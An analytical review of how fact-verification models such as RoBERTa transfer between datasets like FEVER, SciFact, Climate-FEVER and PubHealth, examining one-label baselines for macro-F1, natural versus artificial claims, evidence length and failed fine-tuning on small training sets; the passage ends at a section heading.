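# How well fact-verification models transfer between datasets, and how training-set size and pretraining domain affect it

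## Fact-verification models, their datasets and how transfer is measured

A fact-verification model takes a claim and a piece of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or doesn't settle it (NEI, for "not enough information"). Researchers hope these models will help fact-checkers keep up with false statements online, but most of the labelled training data consists of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia. Transfer is how well a model trained on those claims handles others, for example claims about vaccines or sea levels.

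*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the best-known dataset in the field, gives the example of a claim that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous county in the United States. The verdict is "supported", based on two sentences from Wikipedia. One places the riots in Los Angeles County in April and May 1992, and the other identifies that county as the most populous in the country. With only one of these sentences, the right verdict would be "not enough information" (NEI). If the claim said "least populous" instead, the two sentences would refute it.

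A complete fact-checking system also has to find the evidence. Most transfer studies skip that step and give the model its evidence, often gold evidence, meaning sentences that human annotators selected.

### How an encoder learns to give verdicts

Most of the models in these studies are encoders, which are neural networks that turn text into numbers, such as BERT and its successor RoBERTa. They train in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict hidden words in a very large amount of ordinary text. Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden words are the answers. The pretraining text can differ between models. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) describes BioBERT, a BERT model trained on biomedical abstracts and articles, and SciBERT, trained on 1.14 million papers from computer science and biomedicine.

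Fine-tuning comes next, and it does need labels. Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, follow the standard recipe. They join the claim and the evidence into one sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between the two. The encoder produces a list of numbers for every word or word fragment in the sequence, but only the list at the front marker, call it *h*, goes any further. A small classifier multiplies *h* by a table of weights to get three scores, one per verdict, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

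probability of verdict *v* = exp(score of *v*) / sum of exp(score) over all three verdicts

The training loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct verdict. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights of both the encoder and the classifier to reduce the loss over all the labelled pairs.

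This procedure does not force the model to compare the claim with the evidence. If a phrase happens to correlate with the label "refuted" in the training set, relying on it lowers the loss as well as using the evidence would. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. The model also learns how common each verdict is, because favouring the common ones lowers the loss when a pair is unclear. Both effects are harmless, or even useful, as long as the test claims come from the same collection as the training claims.

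### Why anyone needs transfer

The fields where false claims do the most damage tend to have few labelled examples. Sarrouti and colleagues note that misinformation led people to fake and unproven cures during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *CLIMATE-FEVER*, Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) say they worked on climate claims because misinformation has confused the public and stalled support for climate measures.

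Labelling claims for fact verification takes a lot of work. FEVER needed 50 annotators with a good command of English, who spent two or three minutes at most on a typical claim. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) recruited life-science students and specialists in scientific text processing to label scientific claims, and produced 809 training claims. FEVER has about 180 times as many. Training on the large Wikipedia datasets and using the model elsewhere would reduce the need for new labels, but models mostly transfer poorly, according to tests across eight data sources in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification* (Pan, Zhang and Kan, 2023).

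### The datasets

The claims in the three large Wikipedia collections are artificial, meaning that people wrote them from a source text. For FEVER, annotators saw a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims that each contained a single fact. They then altered their own claims by paraphrasing or negating them, replacing an entity, or making them broader or narrower. Annotators who had not seen the source sentence gave the verdicts.

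VitaminC pairs each claim with nearly identically worded evidence passages, one of which supports the claim while another does not. FoolMeTwice comes from a game that Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues ran among Google employees (*Fool Me Twice*, 2021). Players wrote true or false claims from a Wikipedia page, and other players had to spot the false one under time pressure. A writer earned more when the opponent needed more time and more hints to answer correctly, so easy claims earned little. The game had no NEI option.

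Natural claims come from the web, fact-checkers or scientific writing. Diggelmann and colleagues found Climate-FEVER's 1,535 claims through web searches. Before filtering, half came from scientifically informed sources and half from climate sceptics. A retrieval system picked five Wikipedia sentences for each claim, and annotators gave a separate verdict for each sentence. For HealthVer, Sarrouti and colleagues took claims from search-engine snippets that answered 80 questions about COVID-19 and checked them against abstracts of research papers. FAVIQ's claims were converted from ambiguous questions asked by real users.

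The distinction between natural and artificial claims is not always clear. SciFact's claims are based on sentences in which one paper cites another. Annotators rewrote these sentences, and an expert created the false claims by negating true ones. Wadden and colleagues call the claims natural, but Sarrouti and colleagues call them synthetic.

*COVID-Fact* (Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan, 2021) took 1,296 true claims from the titles of posts on a moderated Reddit forum. It generated 2,790 false claims by using a language model to replace a key word in the true ones, so that "Oxford vaccine triggers immune response" became "Oxford vaccine inhibits immune response". Pan and colleagues classify the whole dataset as natural claims, although all its refuted claims are machine-edited.

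PubHealth needs the most care, because its "evidence" is a journalist's judgment of the claim, written after checking it. For example, the evidence for a claim that watching *Peppa Pig* raises the risk of autism states that neither the supposed Harvard study nor its author exists. A model can do well on such pairs by recognising the tone of a debunking. For the supported claims, Kotonya and Toni assumed that health headlines from the Associated Press and Reuters were true. Those headlines make up 4,103 of the 6,176 true claims, and the evidence for each is the opening paragraph of the same article. In the version that Pan and colleagues use, only 4% of PubHealth's claims are NEI.

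| Dataset | Training examples | Claims | Evidence | Supported / refuted / NEI, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 145,449 | artificial | Wikipedia sentences | 55 / 20 / 25 |
| VitaminC | 370,653 | artificial | Wikipedia sentences | 50 / 35 / 15 |
| FoolMeTwice | 10,419 | artificial | Wikipedia sentences | 49 / 51 / none |
| Climate-FEVER, single sentences | 6,140 | natural | one retrieved Wikipedia sentence | 25 / 11 / 64 |
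| Climate-FEVER, whole claims | 1,103 | natural | five retrieved Wikipedia sentences together | 47 / 19 / 34 |
| SciFact | 809 | natural, rewritten by annotators | abstracts of research papers | 41 / 21 / 38 |
| PubHealth | 8,370 | natural | journalist's written judgment | 60 / 36 / 4 |
| COVID-Fact | 3,268 | natural if supported, machine-altered if refuted | sentences from linked sources and search results | 32 / 68 / none |
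| FAVIQ | 17,008 | natural, converted from questions | Wikipedia paragraph | 50 / 50 / none |
| HealthVer | 10,590 | natural | passages from research abstracts | 36 / 23 / 42 |

The figures for FEVER, FoolMeTwice, SciFact and HealthVer are training counts from the papers that introduced them, with shares rounded. The rest come from Pan and colleagues, who seem to pool training and evaluation data when calculating shares. Their shares for FEVER, 52 / 22 / 26, match those of its training and evaluation claims combined. Sizes also differ slightly between studies. For example, Pan and colleagues count 868 training examples for SciFact, probably because some claims come with more than one abstract.

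### Text, label shares and the meaning of a label

Two datasets can differ in their text, in the proportion of each label, and in what a label means. A method that corrects for one of these differences may not help with the others.

The datasets' text differs in topic, wording and length. Diggelmann and colleagues compare one of FEVER's rare climate claims, "The Gray wolf is threatened by global warming", with a web claim alleging that the UN's climate panel is misleading humanity and that a solar-driven cooling period is near. The web claim combines an accusation, a prediction and a causal theory. Pan and colleagues report an average claim length of 9 tokens (roughly, words or punctuation marks) in FEVER and 23 in Climate-FEVER. Evidence length ranges from about 30 tokens in VitaminC to 138 in PubHealth and 305 in FAVIQ. Of these differences, topic is the one that pretraining on specialist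 text might plausibly address.

Label shares vary just as widely. NEI makes up 64% of Climate-FEVER's sentence pairs and 4% of PubHealth. A model learns the label shares of its training data, and these can decide its verdict on an unclear pair. For example, a model trained on FEVER might give a pair probabilities of 0.50 for supported, 0.10 for refuted and 0.40 for NEI, making its verdict "supported". Adjusting for Climate-FEVER's sentence pairs means multiplying each probability by the label's share there divided by its share in FEVER, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1. The probabilities become about 0.17, 0.04 and 0.78, and the verdict changes to NEI. This correction would be enough if the datasets differed only in their label shares and the new dataset's shares were known, but they often aren't known.

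Differences in what the labels mean are harder to deal with. FEVER's annotators chose "not enough info" (NEI) when nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim, and they were told to err on the side of caution. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer was not enough to refute the claim that she is Canadian, since people can hold two citizenships. HealthVer applies its labels more loosely. It labels the claim that vitamin D lowers the risk of COVID-19 as "refuted", based on a study of 51 countries that found no correlation between vitamin D levels and recovery or death rates. An annotator following FEVER's instructions could reasonably have chosen NEI, because the study measured recovery and death, and the claim is about risk. HealthVer also counts a claim with several parts as supported when the evidence backs one part and is neutral on the others.

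Datasets also differ in what the verdict applies to. In FEVER it applies to the claim, given all of Wikipedia. In SciFact and HealthVer it applies to a claim paired with one text, so the same claim can have different verdicts with different texts. In HealthVer, another study, which found higher predicted infection rates among people short of vitamin D, supports the same vitamin D claim. Climate-FEVER has verdicts both for each pair of claim and sentence and for the whole claim. A whole claim counts as supported if at least one of its five sentences supports it and none refutes it, which is why NEI falls from 64% of the sentence pairs to 34% of the claims. The 153 claims with evidence on both sides are labelled "disputed", and the whole-claim version in the table appears to leave them out.

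FEVER has no annotated evidence for NEI claims, so anyone who trains on them has to supply some. Thorne and colleagues tried a sentence from the closest Wikipedia page and a sentence drawn at random from all of Wikipedia. With the random sentence, a model can learn to predict NEI whenever the text is off topic. HealthVer's annotators instead looked for sentences that were relevant but didn't settle the claim, which makes NEI much harder to recognise.

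PubHealth has no NEI label of its own at all. Its four labels are true, false, mixture and unproven, and each study has to convert them. Sarrouti and colleagues count "mixture" as refuted and "unproven" as NEI. The shares that Pan and colleagues report fit a version that drops the mixtures. By the counts in the PubHealth paper, the first conversion makes 45% of the claims refuted and the second about 35%. (Kotonya and Toni write that most of their claims are false, and Sarrouti and colleagues repeat it, but the same counts show 6,176 true and 3,570 false.)

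When two datasets define their labels differently, the same claim and evidence can have a different correct verdict in each. A model can be right on both only if it can tell which dataset the pair came from. Labelled examples from the new dataset can show the model how labels are used there, but unlabelled text from the new field can't.

Agreement among human annotators also varies between datasets. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, FEVER's annotators reached 0.68, SciFact's 0.75 and HealthVer's 0.76, but Climate-FEVER's reached only 0.33. The papers don't all use the same statistic, but a gap of that size suggests that some of Climate-FEVER's verdicts are close to a matter of opinion, which should keep any model from scoring very high on them.

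### Macro-F1 and the one-label score

Transfer studies train a model on one dataset, the source, and test it on a different one, the target. An in-domain score comes from training and testing on the same dataset. In zero-shot transfer, the model trains on no examples from the target. In few-shot transfer, it trains on the source and then on a few target examples; Pan and colleagues use 50 per verdict.

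The usual measure is macro-F1. For one verdict, say "refuted", precision is the share of the model's "refuted" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the truly refuted claims that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the claims that the model correctly calls refuted, FP the claims it wrongly calls refuted, and FN the refuted claims it misses. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the verdicts, normally on a scale of 0 to 100. Each verdict has equal weight, however rare it is. Some papers weight each F1 by the label's share instead, as Diggelmann and colleagues do, and their figures aren't comparable with macro-F1.

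A macro-F1 of 20 means little until one knows what a useless model would get. Take a model that gives every claim the same verdict, and let *p* be the share of test claims for which that verdict is correct. Out of *N* claims, TP is *pN*, FP is (1 − *p*)*N*, and FN is zero, so the F1 for that verdict is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The other verdicts have no true positives, and their F1 is zero. Averaging gives the one-label score:

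- with three verdicts, 2*p* / (3(1 + *p*))
- with two verdicts, *p* / (1 + *p*)

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) report in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* that FEVER's development set, the part held back for testing, has 6,666 claims for each verdict. A model that gives every claim the same verdict therefore has *p* = 1/3, an F1 of 0.5 for that verdict and a macro-F1 of 16.7. On PubHealth, a model that calls every claim "supported" has *p* = 0.60, an F1 of 0.75 for that verdict and a macro-F1 of 25.0, although it gets 60% of the claims right.

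When a model gives every claim the same verdict, its score depends on which verdict that is. On PubHealth, labeling every claim "refuted" scores 17.6, and labeling every claim NEI scores 2.6. A model that learned to predict NEI for everything, from a dataset with many NEI pairs, will therefore score far worse on PubHealth than one that always predicts "supported". Both will score poorly, and the difference between them doesn't reflect any ability to verify claims.

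Random guessing among three balanced verdicts gives a macro-F1 of about 33, twice the score of a model that always predicts the same label. A score of 25 on FEVER's development set is therefore better than always predicting one label but worse than random guessing.

In the PubHealth evaluation set of Pan and colleagues, only 42 of the 1,050 claims (4%) are NEI. Because macro-F1 weights the three verdicts equally, a third of it depends on those 42 claims and any others the model wrongly calls NEI. Changing a few answers on the 42 can move the macro-F1 by a few points.

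Scores also depend on the number of verdicts. FoolMeTwice, COVID-Fact and FAVIQ have no NEI claims, so studies that include them drop NEI from the other datasets and test on two verdicts. With balanced labels, a model that always gives the same verdict then scores 33.3 rather than 16.7, and on COVID-Fact a model that always answers "refuted" scores 40.5. Two-verdict scores are higher partly for this reason and partly because the task is easier.

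Many papers express the loss in transfer as a percentage of the in-domain score. This understates the loss because it ignores the score a model can get by always giving the same answer. Suppose a model scores 80 on PubHealth when trained on it and 40 when trained on another dataset. A model that always answers "supported" scores 25, so the transferred model keeps half of the in-domain score but only 15 of the 55 points above that baseline, or 27%.

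## Training on one dataset and testing on the others

One of the first tests of transfer in fact verification came with the Climate-FEVER dataset. Diggelmann and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, on FEVER. For each claim, they gave it the five Wikipedia sentences that their retrieval system ranked highest. The model chose the right verdict for 77.69% of the claims in FEVER's development set and 38.78% of those in Climate-FEVER, excluding the disputed claims.

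A model that always answered "supported" would get 47.4%, because 655 of the 1,382 test claims are supported. The FEVER-trained model scores almost nine points lower. The paper calls this result only slightly better than chance, which is fair if chance means picking one of three verdicts at random.

The model mostly errs by answering NEI. It gave that answer for about 74% of all claims and for 80% of the supported ones, and it labelled only 10.5% of the supported claims correctly. (One table in the paper swaps its supported and NEI rows, so these figures come from the confusion matrix.) FEVER's label shares can't be the reason, because only a quarter of its training claims are NEI.

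Diggelmann and colleagues suspect that the difference between real and artificial claims makes transfer difficult. One of their claims is that losing Greenland's ice sheet would raise the oceans by six metres. The retrieved sentences give a figure of about seven, but the annotators still counted them as support. The rule for labelling whole claims may add to the difficulty. Another claim describes a study that attributed half of a warming trend to cities. Four of the five retrieved sentences cover the researchers' careers and other publications, but the one that describes the finding is enough to make the claim "supported".

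The 39-point fall is only partly due to transfer, because Climate-FEVER is hard even for models trained on it. In *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation*, Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2021) trained several models on part of the dataset and tested them on the rest. With three possible verdicts, the models were right between 49% and 59% of the time. The splits and the labelling rule differ a little from the original test, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about half of the fall comes from the harder dataset and half from training on a different one.

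Training on FEVER may even be worse than no fact-checking training. In *Zero-Shot Fact-Checking with Semantic Triples and Knowledge Graphs*, Yuan and Vlachos (2023) split claims and evidence into triples of subject, relation and object. They then compared the triples using a model trained only on general sentence pairs, labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. They used fact-checking data only to set three thresholds, on FEVER. On Climate-FEVER, their method beat a strong FEVER-trained system by more than 10 percentage points.

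### Eleven datasets, each against the others

With a single pair of datasets, it's hard to tell whether poor transfer is due to the source or the target. Pan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an encoder with 355 million parameters, separately on each of 11 datasets and tested each model zero-shot on the other ten.

The 11 datasets come from eight sources. FEVER, Climate-FEVER and SciFact each appear twice, once with sentences as evidence and once with a longer passage. The longer passage is a Wikipedia paragraph for FEVER, a research abstract for SciFact, and the five retrieved sentences together for Climate-FEVER. One test has three verdicts and uses the eight datasets with NEI claims. A second test uses all 11 datasets and has only two verdicts, "supported" and "refuted".

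Nearly all the results in this section come from encoders such as RoBERTa (2019), or close relatives of encoders, released between 2019 and 2023. These models are old by the standards of 2026. Pan and colleagues left out large language models such as GPT-4 because of the cost, so their tables can't show how well current language models handle unfamiliar claims.

The table below gives macro-F1 over three verdicts for the datasets whose evidence is not a long passage. The last row gives the score from always predicting each dataset's most common verdict.

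| Trained on | Tested on FEVER | VitaminC | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | – | 62.11 | 48.70 | 56.15 | 21.61 |
| VitaminC | 65.32 | – | 44.40 | 50.55 | 21.97 |
| Climate-FEVER | 24.47 | 20.25 | – | 39.39 | 8.47 |
| SciFact | 24.50 | 29.22 | 32.50 | – | 4.49 |
| PubHealth | 34.41 | 30.67 | 24.18 | 42.03 | – |
| The same dataset (in-domain) | 89.28 | 86.76 | 62.54 | 54.27 | 72.10 |
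| One-label score | 16.7 | 22.2 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |

Pan and colleagues compare the best transfer score on each target with the in-domain score and report an average drop of 20.8%. The drop calculated from their table is about 20%, but only if models trained on the same source with a different length of evidence count as transferred. For example, the best transfer score on Climate-FEVER passages, 54.59, comes from the model trained on Climate-FEVER sentences. Without these same-source pairs, the average drop is about 24%, or 19 points of macro-F1.

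Results also vary widely around the average. On PubHealth, the best transferred model scores 21.97, which is 70% lower than the in-domain score of 72.10. On SciFact sentences, the FEVER-trained model scores 56.15, higher than the in-domain model's 54.27.

The SciFact result is better read as a tie, because the evaluation set has 321 examples and a gap of two points is well within sampling error. The in-domain model is also a weak baseline, since it had only 868 training examples. *FaVIQ* (2021), which introduced the FAVIQ dataset, reports a similar result. The paper used BART, a model with an encoder and a text-generating decoder, counted NEI as refuted, and had the system retrieve its own evidence. Training on SciFact alone gave 62.0% accuracy on SciFact, while training on FEVER gave 70.0% and training on FAVIQ 74.7%. Always answering with the more common verdict would give 58.7%.

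The same paper also tests models on a collection of 6,422 claims from the fact-checking website Snopes, with one part set aside for testing, and finds the opposite result. A model trained on Snopes claims got 80.6% of the test claims right. The FEVER-trained model got 61.6%, barely more than the 60.1% for always giving the more common verdict, and the FAVIQ-trained model got 68.2%. The transferred models had a little help, because their balance between the two verdicts was adjusted on validation examples from Snopes. FEVER therefore looks like a good substitute for SciFact's own data but almost useless for Snopes. Much of that difference comes from how much usable training data each target dataset has.

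### Scores below the one-label line

In the full three-verdict table of Pan and colleagues, 12 of the 56 transfer scores are lower than the target dataset's one-label score. They are all seven scores on PubHealth, two on VitaminC, two on Climate-FEVER passages and one on Climate-FEVER sentences.

A model can score under the line and still have learned something. Suppose a model answers NEI for 80% of PubHealth's claims, regardless of their label, and gets the remaining 20% right. Its F1 would be 33 for "supported", 33 for "refuted" and about 8 for NEI, because only 4% of the claims are labelled NEI and nearly all its NEI answers are therefore wrong. Its macro-F1 would be about 25, the same as for a model that ignores its input and always answers "supported".

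The test with two verdicts helps to separate these cases. Pan and colleagues removed the NEI claims from every dataset and trained and tested again, so the model has to choose a side. This is how the model trained on FEVER sentences did in both tests:

| Tested on | Three verdicts | One-label score | Two verdicts | One-label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 62.11 | 22.2 | 79.79 | 37.0 |
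| Climate-FEVER sentences | 48.70 | 26.0 | 80.21 | 41.0 |
| SciFact sentences | 56.15 | 20.0 | 87.37 | 39.8 |
| PubHealth | 21.61 | 25.0 | 58.25 | 38.5 |
| FoolMeTwice | – | – | 84.02 | 33.8 |
| COVID-Fact | – | – | 63.99 | 40.5 |
| FAVIQ | – | – | 61.64 | 33.3 |

The score on PubHealth rises from 21.61 to 58.25 when the possible verdicts are reduced from three to two. About 13 of those 37 points come from the scoring alone, since the score for always predicting one label also rises. Most of the rest probably comes from removing the NEI answer. PubHealth's evidence is a journalist's judgment and is on average almost four times as long as FEVER's. A model trained on short encyclopedia sentences may treat such text as not settling the claim and answer NEI, which is nearly always wrong with three verdicts and unavailable with two.

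Training on FEVER helps a little with PubHealth claims. The FEVER-trained model's score of 58.25 is 20 points above the score for giving every claim the same label, but the model trained on PubHealth itself reached F1 scores of 91 on supported claims and 82 on refuted ones, even in the harder three-verdict test.

On Climate-FEVER and SciFact sentences, dropping NEI raises the score by about 31 points, while the one-label score rises by 15 and 20 points, respectively. The FEVER-trained model is therefore fairly good at telling support from refutation in these fields. Its main weakness is deciding when the evidence is insufficient, and the datasets use different standards for this.

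Scores on COVID-Fact and FAVIQ also stay low with two verdicts, and COVID-Fact has faulty labels. *MultiVerS* (2021), a paper on a scientific fact-checking system, examined COVID-Fact's machine-made false claims and found that the evidence refuted only about a third of them. Most of the rest were ungrammatical or unrelated to the evidence. One claim labeled as refuted says that immunity lasts six weeks after infection, and its evidence says that it lasts six months. A model that judged this claim correctly would lose points.

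FaVIQ's difficulty seems more legitimate. *FaVIQ* reports that 60% of a sample of 30 false claims involved an entity, event or property very close to the true one, such as a film with the same title. The paper's best FEVER-trained model got 56% right on claims made from ambiguous questions and 61% on those made from ordinary ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

F1 scores in recent work can still mislead when a model gives nearly every example the same label. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), an encoder trained to spot unsupported statements in chatbot answers scores an F1 of 0.517 and an accuracy of 0.349 on 106 SciFact examples. If 34.9% of the examples belong to the class that the F1 measures, assigning every example to that class gives the same F1 and accuracy. The paper notes that the model predicted nearly all the claims to be hallucinated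 and describes the result as barely above chance.

### Natural and artificial claims as training data

Pan and colleagues found that models trained on artificial claims transferred better to natural claims than models trained on other natural claims did. Averaged over all dataset pairs with three verdicts, models trained on artificial claims lost 37% of the in-domain score when tested on natural claims, while models trained on one natural dataset and tested on another lost 56%. Models trained on natural claims and tested on artificial ones lost 72%.

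PubHealth weighs heavily in these averages, and all of them treat a score of zero as the floor. A cleaner comparison leaves PubHealth out as a target and counts only points above the score from always predicting one label. On the two versions each of Climate-FEVER and SciFact, the average in-domain model scores 32 points above that baseline. Models trained on artificial claims keep 60% of that margin, and models trained on natural claims keep 31%. The order is the same as before, but the gap between artificial and natural claims is wider.

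The two-verdict table shows that part of this gap comes from models that score about the same as giving every claim one verdict. Tested on FEVER passages, the models trained on SciFact sentences, SciFact passages and Climate-FEVER passages score 33.40, 33.38 and 33.37, while giving every claim the same verdict scores 33.3. Across all test sets, 24 of these three models' 30 transfer scores are within 2.5 points of the score for always answering "supported". Even on SciFact's own evaluation claims, with shorter evidence, the model trained on SciFact passages scores only 41.27, compared with 39.8 for always answering "supported".

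The two SciFact models both score 26.64 on COVID-Fact. Two separately trained models would be unlikely to match exactly unless they gave the same verdict to nearly every claim.

These three models seem to have learned little except to answer "supported". Without NEI examples, SciFact has only about 560 training examples and the Climate-FEVER passages about 730, and training-set size explains a good part of the difference between natural and artificial sources. Whatever the cause, three of the seven natural training sets in the two-verdict test did not produce a working fact-verification model, so their low scores don't show whether natural claims are good or bad to learn from.

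Saakyan and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SciFact with two verdicts, and their model scored an F1 of 57.0 on COVID-Fact, more than twice the 26.64 above. Its accuracy was only 56.9%, below the 68% that always answering "refuted" would get. The model had an advantage, because the researchers kept the version of each model that did best on COVID-Fact's validation claims. But it clearly did not give the same verdict to every claim, and its F1 was higher than the 47.0 of their FEVER-trained model.

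In the other direction, their COVID-Fact model scored 80.0 on SciFact, only three points behind a model trained on SciFact. Pan and colleagues got 76.29 on nearly the same test. The two groups' results roughly agree where training clearly worked.

Two more studies found decent transfer between natural datasets in medicine. One, *MultiVerS*, tests transfer among SciFact, HealthVer and COVID-Fact, excluding NEI claims. Training on SciFact and testing on HealthVer, or the reverse, lowered F1 by about 16 points from in-domain scores of 86 and 89. Training on COVID-Fact lowered F1 by 13 points on SciFact and 36 on HealthVer. The system normally trains on FEVER and biomedical data before the target dataset, so artificial claims may also have contributed to these results.

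In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned BioLinkBERT, an encoder pretrained on biomedical papers, on 1,008 examples from HealthVer. With three verdicts, it scored 53.3 on SciFact, close to what RoBERTa-large achieved in the earlier study with 145,000 FEVER examples, though the two studies prepared SciFact differently. The same encoder trained on 1,008 SciFact examples scored only 31.5 on HealthVer, partly because SciFact's NEI examples had no evidence text in this set-up. Training on two natural datasets of the same size and from the same field thus gave very different results.

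Failed training can't explain all of these results, though. FoolMeTwice is artificial and has 10,419 training examples, more than PubHealth (8,370) but fewer than FAVIQ (17,008). In the two-verdict test, the model trained on FoolMeTwice beat the PubHealth model on all six natural targets other than PubHealth, and the FAVIQ model on all six other than FAVIQ. On SciFact sentences, for example, it scored 84.19, against 71.01 for PubHealth and 52.64 for FAVIQ.

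The artificial claims may not be the reason for this, because FoolMeTwice also has much shorter evidence than the other two, and its game rewarded claims that were hard to see through. The tables do support the narrower conclusion that artificial claims from Wikipedia are usable training data for natural ones, since the best score on six of the seven natural targets comes from a model trained on them. The claim that natural data transfer badly because they are natural rests largely on a few very small datasets and on PubHealth, which has unusual evidence.

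### Sentences or passages as evidence

Pan and colleagues also conclude that models transfer better when they train on sentences instead of longer passages. Results are mixed for the three sources that appear both as sentences and as passages.

FEVER supports the conclusion best because its two versions have the same claims and the same number of training examples. With three verdicts, models trained on the sentence version score higher on all six targets from other sources, averaging 46.4 against 27.5 for the other version. On SciFact sentences, the gap is 28 points.

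For Climate-FEVER, training on the sentence version gives better results than training on the passage version on five of six targets, but one of those differences is 0.01 points. The two versions differ in label shares and training-set size as well as length, with 6,140 training examples for single sentences and 1,103 for all five sentences together. For SciFact, the passage version does better on four of the six targets.

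FEVER's advantage also depends heavily on the NEI claims. With only two verdicts, the gap between FEVER sentences and FEVER passages on the same six targets shrinks from 19 points to 6. Most of the benefit of short evidence therefore seems to come from how the model learns to use the NEI label. FEVER's NEI claims come without evidence, so Pan and colleagues used a retrieval system to pick sentences for them in the sentence version. The difference between the two versions may come from the choice of those sentences as much as from the length of the evidence.

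## Changing the amount of training data

In the three-verdict test, excluding pairs from the same source, the best transfer score on every natural target comes from a model trained on FEVER or VitaminC. These are also by far the largest training sets, with 145,327 and 370,653 examples, while PubHealth, the largest natural set in that test, has 8,370. Artificial claims might transfer well because of how people wrote them, or just because there are so many.

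Pan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by cutting every training set to 800 examples and repeating the zero-shot tests. They report that models trained on natural claims then transferred to other natural claims slightly better than models trained on artificial claims did, and conclude that size accounts for much of FEVER's good transfer. Other experiments partly support that conclusion, but this one can't, because several of its models hardly learned to verify claims.

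### Models that give every claim the same verdict

The table shows macro-F1 for the five datasets with short evidence. Two rows give the scores for always answering "supported" and always answering NEI, calculated from each dataset's label shares.

| Trained on 800 examples from | Tested on FEVER | VitaminC | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 16.68 (in-domain) | 22.20 | 13.66 | 19.64 | 24.57 |
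| VitaminC | 16.93 | 29.53 (in-domain) | 13.78 | 20.04 | 24.98 |
| No training, always "supported" | 16.7 | 22.2 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Climate-FEVER | 16.63 | 8.36 | 26.14 (in-domain) | 17.24 | 2.51 |
| No training, always NEI | 16.7 | 8.7 | 26.0 | 17.3 | 2.6 |
| SciFact | 27.43 | 26.80 | 30.50 | 50.72 (in-domain) | 13.06 |
| PubHealth | 28.60 | 26.69 | 18.04 | 22.22 | 52.05 (in-domain) |

On all four targets, the FEVER model scores within half a point of a model that calls every claim "supported". It does no better on FEVER itself, where it scores 16.68. The VitaminC model shows the same pattern on the other four datasets. It varies its answers on its own test claims, but its score of 29.53 is below the 32 or so expected from random guessing among three verdicts. The Climate-FEVER model matches a model that always answers NEI, including on Climate-FEVER.

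In each case the repeated answer is the most common verdict in the training data. A model that can't yet tell pairs apart minimizes its loss by giving each verdict, for every pair, a probability equal to that verdict's share of the training data. For FEVER, those probabilities are 0.55 for "supported", 0.20 for "refuted" and 0.25 for NEI, which gives an average loss of about 1.00, compared with 1.10 if each verdict had a probability of one third. The model always answers "supported" because that verdict always has the highest probability.

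The comparison between natural and artificial claims is meaningless because its result depends on PubHealth, where a model that always predicts "supported" scores about 25 and one that always predicts NEI scores 2.5. On the three natural targets, models trained on artificial claims average 19.4, and models trained on a different natural dataset average 17.3. Pan and colleagues describe the opposite order, although they may have compared the scores in another way, for instance as a share of the in-domain score. Without PubHealth as a target, the averages become 16.8 and 22.0, respectively.

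The gaps are also small compared with the variation between training runs. SciFact has only 868 training examples, so cutting it to 800 removes few of them. Yet after the cut, the SciFact model's score rose from 4.49 to 13.06 on PubHealth and from 16.86 to 28.37 on the passage version of FEVER.

### Why the training failed

About 800 examples can be enough to fine-tune RoBERTa-large. Wadden and colleagues trained it on the 809 claims in SciFact's training set, and it chose the right verdict for 75.7% of the development examples. Always giving the most common verdict would get a little over 40%. The 75.7% is slightly inflated because they used the same development set to pick the best version of the model. They trained for up to 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and tried several learning rates and batch sizes.

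Short training runs often fail because they have too few steps, rather than because the data has too little information. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, count a run as failed if the model is no more accurate than always giving the most common label. They fine-tuned the large version of BERT on 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, on grammar, paraphrase and question answering, with 25 random seeds per dataset. After three epochs, many more runs had failed than with the full datasets. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, only one run failed across all three.

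In a failed run, the gradients, which determine how much each layer changes, almost vanish in the lower layers. The loss then stays close to that of a model that ignores its input. Mosbach and colleagues saw this in both RoBERTa and BERT, and they blame the learning-rate schedule. The standard recipe raises the learning rate from zero over the first 10% of steps. Training for three epochs on 800 examples, in batches of 16, takes 150 steps, so the model reaches the full learning rate after only 15. With all of FEVER, the same recipe would take about 27,000 steps, and the learning rate would rise over the first 2,700.

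Pan and colleagues don't report their batch size or number of epochs, so it isn't certain that too few training steps caused the problem in their control. The number of steps also can't be the full explanation, because Wadden and colleagues' model learned even though they seem to have used batches of 256, which would give fewer than 100 steps in 20 epochs. Their learning rate was half the standard one, which may have helped.

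Models trained on SciFact and PubHealth also worked in the same control, probably because some of the verdicts in these datasets are easy to recognise. PubHealth's evidence is a journalist's judgment, and SciFact has no annotated evidence for its NEI claims. In the full-size test, Pan and colleagues' SciFact model reached an F1 of 82 on NEI but only 18 on refuted claims.

Mosbach and colleagues found that models trained on 1,000 examples did worse on unseen data in all three tasks, even when training was long enough to be stable. A fair comparison of natural and artificial claims at equal training-set size would therefore need models that have each learned their own dataset first.

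### From 800 FEVER claims to 145,000

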